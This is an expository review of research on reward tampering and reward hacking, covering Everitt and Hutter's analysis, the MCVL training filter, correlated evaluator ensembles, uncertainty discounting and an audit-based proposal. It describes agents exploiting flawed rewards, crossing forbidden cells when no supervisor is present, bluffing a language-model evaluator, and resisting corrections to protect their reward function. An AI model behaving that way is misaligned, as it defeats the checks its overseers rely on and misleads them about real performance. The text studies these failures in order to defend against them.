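In all of these results, the agent leaves the process that computes its reward intact. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) examines what a capable planner would have an incentive to do if it could change the reward function, its training feedback or its inputs.

In their example, an agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. It earns 1 for each diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for each rock. Stepping on a certain tile changes the value of rocks from −1 to +1. An ordinary agent predicts a reward of 1 for delivering a diamond, and 2 for stepping on the tile and delivering both a diamond and a rock, so it has an incentive to step on the tile.

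The proposed remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2007, is to judge every plan by the reward function in force when the agent chooses. Rocks are worth −1 at that moment, so the second plan now scores 0 and the honest plan still scores 1. A training safeguard for today's models builds on the same idea.

The agent must be able to use the current function to evaluate states it has never visited. Learning to predict rewards from experience would not be enough, because an agent that had stepped on the tile a few times would correctly predict that doing so leads to more reward, and would again have an incentive to step on it.

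The design also has a drawback, which depends on whether the agent takes future changes to its reward function into account. An agent that does will protect its current function, because a later version of itself with different rewards would spoil its plans. It therefore has a reason to resist its users' corrections as well as accidental damage. An agent that plans as if its reward function will never change has no reason to resist either, so it will walk across the tile if that is the shortest route. It may also start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop, even if it can predict that its users will later want no more diamonds.

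Neither version fixes a reward function that was wrong from the start. An agent could exploit such a function without changing it, as the boat in *CoastRunners* did.

### When corrupting a belief pays

An agent can also exploit a reward function that is computed from camera images, for example by taping a picture of a diamond to the lens. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's belief about the world instead. An agent that taped up the picture knows that there is no diamond behind it, so the picture would not earn it a reward.

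This seems to give the agent a reason to corrupt its belief instead. According to Everitt and Hutter, whether doing so increases its reward depends on when the agent holds the belief that determines the reward. For example, the agent might choose between a plan that delivers one real diamond and a plan that alters its memory so that it later believes it delivered ten.

| Plan | Real diamonds | Reward from present belief about the outcome | Reward from later belief |
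|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alter the memory | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An agent that judges plans by its present beliefs predicts that altering its memory will achieve nothing, so it has no reason to do so. If the reward instead depends on what the agent will believe later, altering its memory is the better plan. Everitt and Hutter's designs all judge plans by the agent's present beliefs.

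Training on internal signals is closer to the unsafe case. Delta-Belief-RL, for example, rewards a rise in the agent's later belief without checking that belief against an earlier prediction. The answer key limits the reward to belief in the right word, but Everitt and Hutter's argument gives no further reason to think the training is safe. Their argument also covers only agents that plan with a model, and they note that the question may be subtler for other agents.

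Similar reasoning applies to agents that learn their reward function from feedback. In another version of the grid, an expert gives accurate feedback about which objects are valuable, and a fool approves of everything. An agent that takes all feedback at face value does best by visiting the fool and then collecting both rocks and diamonds. An agent that treats the true values as an unknown fact and updates by Bayes' rule can't gain by planning to become convinced that rocks are valuable, because its expected belief after feedback must equal its belief beforehand.

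That protection requires an accurate account of how likely the expert and the fool are to give each answer. The agent never observes the true values, so it can't learn this from the feedback alone, and the designer has to supply it. An agent that trusts both equally may ask both and average their answers.

An agent with no incentive to corrupt its beliefs can still have inaccurate ones. When it plans with its present beliefs, it still relies on a learned model, and it can choose a plan because the model is wrong about that plan. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that, in practice, policies often exploit errors in their world models. They expect this to be less dangerous than reward tampering because it usually leaves the agent ineffective.

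### How belief errors reach a learned reward

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, ask how much harm inaccurate beliefs do when a reward model learns from them. In their setting, people compare recorded interactions whose true state, such as a user's goals, is hidden. A program uses a learned model to estimate that state at each step, and a reward model learns from the estimates and the comparisons.

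The first part of the proof limits the error in the beliefs. Under its assumptions, the average error after t steps is at most

c × (1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α), with α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_O).

Here c is the new error that each update can add, and it is proportional to the error in the learned model's parameters. κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two hidden states, and κ_O is the same for observations. Both lie between 0 and 1. When κ_P is high, the hidden state soon stops depending on its earlier values, so old mistakes about it no longer matter.

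The bound holds only if α is below 1. If κ_P is 0.8 and κ_O is 0.5, α is 0.5 and the average error never exceeds 2c. If κ_P is only 0.5, α is 1.25 and the bound no longer applies. A hidden word or a patient's disease doesn't change during the conversation, so κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1. This part of the proof therefore doesn't cover twenty questions or medical diagnosis, two of the main tasks for belief rewards.

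The second part accepts beliefs from any source, provided that their average error over each interaction is at most some known value ε. Where an exact posterior is available, a designer could measure that error directly. If the true reward is linear in known features and people's choices follow the usual preference formula, the error in the learned reward is at most the sum of

- a sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of comparisons N grows, and
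- an error from inaccurate beliefs, which is roughly proportional to √ε when ε is small.

More comparisons reduce only the sampling error. Halving the bound on the rest of the error requires beliefs that are about four times as accurate. The constants can be enormous because one factor grows exponentially with the length of the interaction. That factor is already about 22,000 for five-step interactions when features and reward weights are limited to size 1. The bound is therefore more useful for showing what the error depends on than for predicting its size.

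Once the reward model is trained, optimising a policy against it doesn't change its parameters, so the bound on those parameters still holds. But the bound doesn't limit how much true reward the optimised policy loses. Zolnouri and Cayci compare accurate and inaccurate beliefs on the same recorded histories. A new policy produces different histories, on which the beliefs may be less accurate. They leave policy optimisation to future work.

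The measure of reward error gives most weight to the kinds of difference that appear often in the recorded comparisons. For a feature that never differed between the recorded interactions, the bound is no tighter than the limit the designer had already placed on the size of the reward weights. If the learned reward overrates such a feature, a policy can raise its score by producing more of it, and the bound does not limit the resulting loss.

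## Screening training when no exact reference exists

An agent that judges its plans by its current reward function has no incentive to tamper with that function. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, used this idea to filter training data. Their method, MCVL, works without an exact posterior, an answer key or a verifier. Before the agent learns from a surprising experience, a program forecasts how learning from it would change the agent's behaviour. The program rejects the experience if the change would be harmful according to the agent's current estimate of reward.

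### Two forecasts for one experience

MCVL wraps around algorithms that store past experiences and train on random samples of them. Each experience, or transition, consists of a state, an action, the reward received and the next state. The agent has a value function Q, which estimates the total future reward after an action, and MCVL adds a reward model R, which predicts the reward for a single step. For each new transition, the program takes these steps:

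1. It compares the observed reward with R's prediction. If they are close, it stores the transition without a check.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the agent and trains each for l steps. One copy trains on the stored transitions alone, and the other also gets the new transition.
3. It runs both resulting policies for n steps from the same k starting states, and scores each run with frozen copies of R and Q.
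4. If the average score with the new transition is at least as high as without it, the program stores the transition. If not, it discards the transition and resets the environment.

The score of a run is

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where γ is the discount factor. After each decision, the real agent takes an ordinary training step, which updates R and Q. The estimate is therefore frozen only during a check, and afterwards it learns from whatever the filter admitted.

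In the Box Moving gridworld, the agent should move a box upwards, but a button at the bottom gives a spurious reward of 5, and pressing it repeatedly moves the box down. The copy trained on this reward learns to press the button. R's training data contained no such bonus, so R scores that copy lower than the other, and MCVL discards the transition. In a variant where collecting the bonus didn't interfere with the task, MCVL kept every transition and learned the best policy. A simpler rule that discarded every transition with a surprising reward also threw away useful experience and did worse.

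The forecast has to cover enough training steps for the agent's behaviour to change. Opryshko and colleagues found the check unreliable when it compared the policy before and after a single step, because by the time one step changed the behaviour, Q and R already scored the exploit highly.

### Seven tasks with planted flaws

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each.

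| Task | Intended behaviour | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move the box up | Press the bonus button, which moves the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden cell | Cross the cell when no supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | Use a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Deliver diamonds, not rocks | Flip a switch that raises the reward for rocks to 10 |
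| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Hold the arm in one small region for 15 steps to earn 50 |
| Ant | Walk forward | Hit the ground hard at speed to trigger a faulty sensor |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | Run with the front end low to trigger a faulty sensor |

The ordinary agents learned the exploits. In all seven tasks, agents trained with MCVL ended up performing the intended task about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. A penalty for moving away from a safe policy would often have failed here. In Rocks and Diamonds, no penalty strength ranked the intended policy above both the safe starting policy and the exploit in any of the ten runs.

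In Tomato Watering, MCVL worked only when it ran its forecasts in a model that tracked which tomatoes were really watered, which is close to giving it a reference signal. The forecasts in the other main experiments also ran in the true simulator. The researchers tried a learned simulator only in Box Moving, where it also worked.

MCVL also needs seed data free of hacking, because R and Q have to learn what normal progress looks like before they can score an exploit as worse. For the robots, random movement was enough, since it almost never triggered the planted flaws. For the gridworlds, the seed data came from safe versions with the exploit removed, which a designer can build only for a known exploit. In Box Moving, 300 steps of seed training were enough for every run to avoid hacking, but with none, MCVL did no better than the ordinary agent.

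Each check takes 2l training steps and 2kn simulated steps. With the default gridworld settings, that is 10,000 training steps and 1,200 simulated ones, so one check involves as many updates as the agent's entire main training phase. Checking only surprising rewards keeps the total manageable. Training took 1.8 times as long as usual for Reacher, 3.0 times for Ant and 4.2 times for HalfCheetah. But these networks are very small, and thousands of extra updates to judge one sample would take far more compute for a language model.

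### When the frozen estimate is wrong

If the score of each forecast policy is within ε of its true return, MCVL rejects every transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The factor is 2 because the two scores can be wrong in opposite directions. Suppose ε is 5 and the true return is 100 without the transition and 92 with it. The scores could then be 95 and 97, and MCVL would admit a harmful transition. If the true return with the transition were 89, its score would be at most 94, and MCVL would reject the transition.

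The error in the score is at most

ε = (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × (largest error in R) + γⁿ × (largest error in Q).

With the default values, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, the multipliers are about 15.7 and 0.21, so an error of 0.05 in each predicted reward can add up to about 0.8. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real margin to be smaller than 2ε, because both forecasts share the same networks and starting states and many errors therefore cancel, except those that inflate only the exploit's forecast. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so small losses from many admitted transitions could accumulate.

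Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that if R has already learned to reward an exploit, such as the circling in *CoastRunners*, the filter will let it through.

In their most informative experiment, they removed the filter, froze R after the seed training, and trained the agent directly on R's predictions. Performance matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so in those tasks a reward model that had never learned the exploit was enough protection. In Absent Supervisor, where the frozen model was inaccurate, performance collapsed, and nine of ten runs ended below the worst run trained on the true reward. In one Ant run, the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while real performance collapsed, as happens when language models overoptimise a frozen reward model. MCVL uses a similar estimate only to accept or reject data, which gives the agent fewer chances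 to find the estimate's errors.

The filter also has weaknesses. In Absent Supervisor, it caught the exploit less consistently when the environment showed ten supervisors instead of one, a purely visual change. In early trials with short forecasts, a policy that stood still and exploited the reward could outscore a non-exploiting policy that first had to cross low-reward states.

### What disagreement can reveal

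R can be wrong without giving any sign of it. A common remedy is to train an ensemble of several models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Models trained from different starting points tend to agree where they have plenty of data and diverge where they are extrapolating. Designers who use this method assume that error is large where disagreement is large, but to rely on the warning they also need error to be small where the models agree.

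Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how this second assumption fails. Suppose J judges each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. The error in their average score has variance

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

while their expected disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores around the average, is

σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

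The two always add up to σ². For four judges with σ² = 1:

| Correlation of errors | Variance of the averaged error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

As the judges' mistakes become more alike, their average score gets less accurate and disagreement among them becomes a weaker warning of error. If every judge gives a reply 8 out of 10, the reply may deserve an 8, or they may all have overrated a reply that deserves a 5. The scores are the same in both cases, so only evidence from outside the ensemble can distinguish them.

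In a test with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. By their formula, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8. Averaging still helped when judges chose among 32 answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Compared with one judge, five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often and overrated their choice less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the five clearly beat the plain average at choosing correct answers.

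*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) helps explain the benefit of averaging by proving that gains in the averaged reward carry over to the true reward if the two are close. If all the members share an error, adding more members won't bring the average close to the true reward. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) had already reported that ensembles of language models beat single reward models, especially when the members had differed since pretraining, but that policies still learned exploits that worked on every member.

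*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using as the reward the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but collapsed when training continued. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and state that it was the only logical conclusion. Adding three frozen evaluators from other model families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because most of the evaluators scored the same empty reasoning highly.

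### Acting on the warning

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces an action's estimated value μ according to two kinds of disagreement:

score = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)).

Here σ_m is the disagreement among five value estimates, and σ_h is the disagreement among three simulated human annotators. With Singha's settings, λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, an action worth 4 scores 1.33 if both disagreements are 1. The agent would therefore prefer an action worth 2 with no disagreement, which scores 2.

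In a grid with three traps that give misleading rewards, discounting cut trap visits over the last 100 episodes by 93.6%, from 4,289.5 to 274, but training took two to three times the resources. However, Singha made one annotator five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere, so the experiment built in the link between disagreement and error that the method relies on. In a smaller grid, discounting by the value estimates alone still reduced visits from 16.2 to 4. It is less clear that the agent learned the task, because its average reward in the larger grid was 1.23 per episode and reaching the goal gives 10. It apparently avoided the traps without often reaching the goal.

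*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of models that rate each step of a solution by the chance that it will lead to a right answer. A small network, trained on held-out solutions, gives more weight to the members it predicts will be reliable on that kind of step. The program then shifts weight towards the members that give lower ratings, to counter overestimation. Across four benchmarks, this reduced the average Brier score from 0.209 to 0.173. Choosing the best of 16 answers by these ratings gave 56.5% accuracy, compared with 55.0% for a standard model and 54.3% for majority voting.

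That gain is modest, and the optimisation was weak because Qiao and colleagues didn't train a policy on the ratings. The cautious rating is also a weighted average, so if every member rates a bad step at 0.8 or more, the cautious rating will be at least 0.8. This could easily happen here, because all the members take the same hidden state from one shared network as input.

When an agent trains in a world model, the program can stop using the model's predictions once they become too uncertain. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an ensemble of models predicts a robot's next state, and the agent practises in the resulting simulation. The program ends a simulated run when the models' predictions for one step differ too much, or when smaller uncertainties add up past a limit. A one-wheeled robot trained this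 way raced substantially better than a conventional controller after 11 minutes of real-world data. This is the best practical result among these safeguards, partly because the robot keeps collecting real-world data, which can correct mistakes that all the models share.

Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that the model has enough capacity to represent the robot's dynamics, and they apply the method to direct measurements of the robot's state. In image-based world models, disagreement can be a poor guide to error. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied a widely used type of these models on four simulated control tasks. When a simulated run began in an unfamiliar state, the model tended to drift back towards familiar ones, even if the real system would have gone elsewhere. The ensemble's disagreement then shrank while its predictions remained far from reality,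 so a cut-off based on disagreement would let such a run continue. If the familiar states were also high-reward ones, the model predicted too much reward.

### Can safeguards keep up with optimisation?

A more general argument is that fixing rewards one loophole at a time will eventually fail. An agent that exploits a flawed reward is optimising correctly, but for the wrong function. Each new test or monitor changes that function but leaves other gaps. Longer tasks and more capable agents increase the number of possible exploits, and agents search for them more thoroughly with more training, while people still find and close them one by one.

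Training the reward model against the policy would automate the defence and balance the computing power on the two sides, but not the information available to them. The policy can get unlimited feedback from the reward model, while the reward model can learn what people want only from a limited supply of human judgements. Extra computation therefore can't determine which behaviour is acceptable in cases those judgements don't settle.

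The proposed alternative resembles a legal system:

- An agent that faces an impossible task or a broken test can appeal, with evidence that a separate judge can check.
- The verifier keeps a record of past exploits and writes new tests based on them.
- After the task, the agent reports any cheating in a separate stage, with a separate reward for honesty.
- Disputes go to judges with more computing power, and finally to people. Random audits also cover cases where everyone agrees.

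To discourage frivolous appeals, the agent states the probability that its appeal will succeed and receives a penalty equal to the squared error. If the true chance is 20%, the average penalty is 0.16 for stating 20% and 0.65 for stating 90%. An appeal gives the agent an honest alternative when it could otherwise pass a task only by cheating. The proposal is meant to make cheating harder than doing the work, not to eliminate reward hacking.

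The ensemble results support the argument about information but also weaken the case for parts of the remedy. If the verifier, the reporting stage and the higher judge are all language models with similar training, they may agree because they share a mistake, and Afrin and Shihab's proof applies to them too. Adding more judges therefore does not replace evidence from a different source.

MCVL is the best evidence that a defence needn't address each loophole separately. One rule blocked seven different exploits, and for the three robots nobody had to remove the exploit from the seed data. But the researchers planted those exploits in small environments, and the Ant run without the filter shows how a policy can defeat a learned estimate by optimising it directly.

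The strongest counter to the argument is another experiment by Rentschler and Roberts, who showed the evaluator the true answer on a small share of the training problems but hid it from the model being trained. With true answers on 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable over a training run as long as the one that had previously ended in collapse. With 1%, it declined only slightly. The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few true answers were enough. If an evaluator that has seen the true answer gives "Yes" a probability of one in a million, the reward is −13.8, so a rare check can outweigh many small gains from bluffing.

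This favours the proposal's random audits over its extra layers of judges, provided the audits bring in outside information and carry a heavy penalty. It also suggests that a small amount of trusted information can be enough. But grade-school mathematics has exact answers, while an audit of open-ended work would have to rely on a judge that the policy might also learn to fool.
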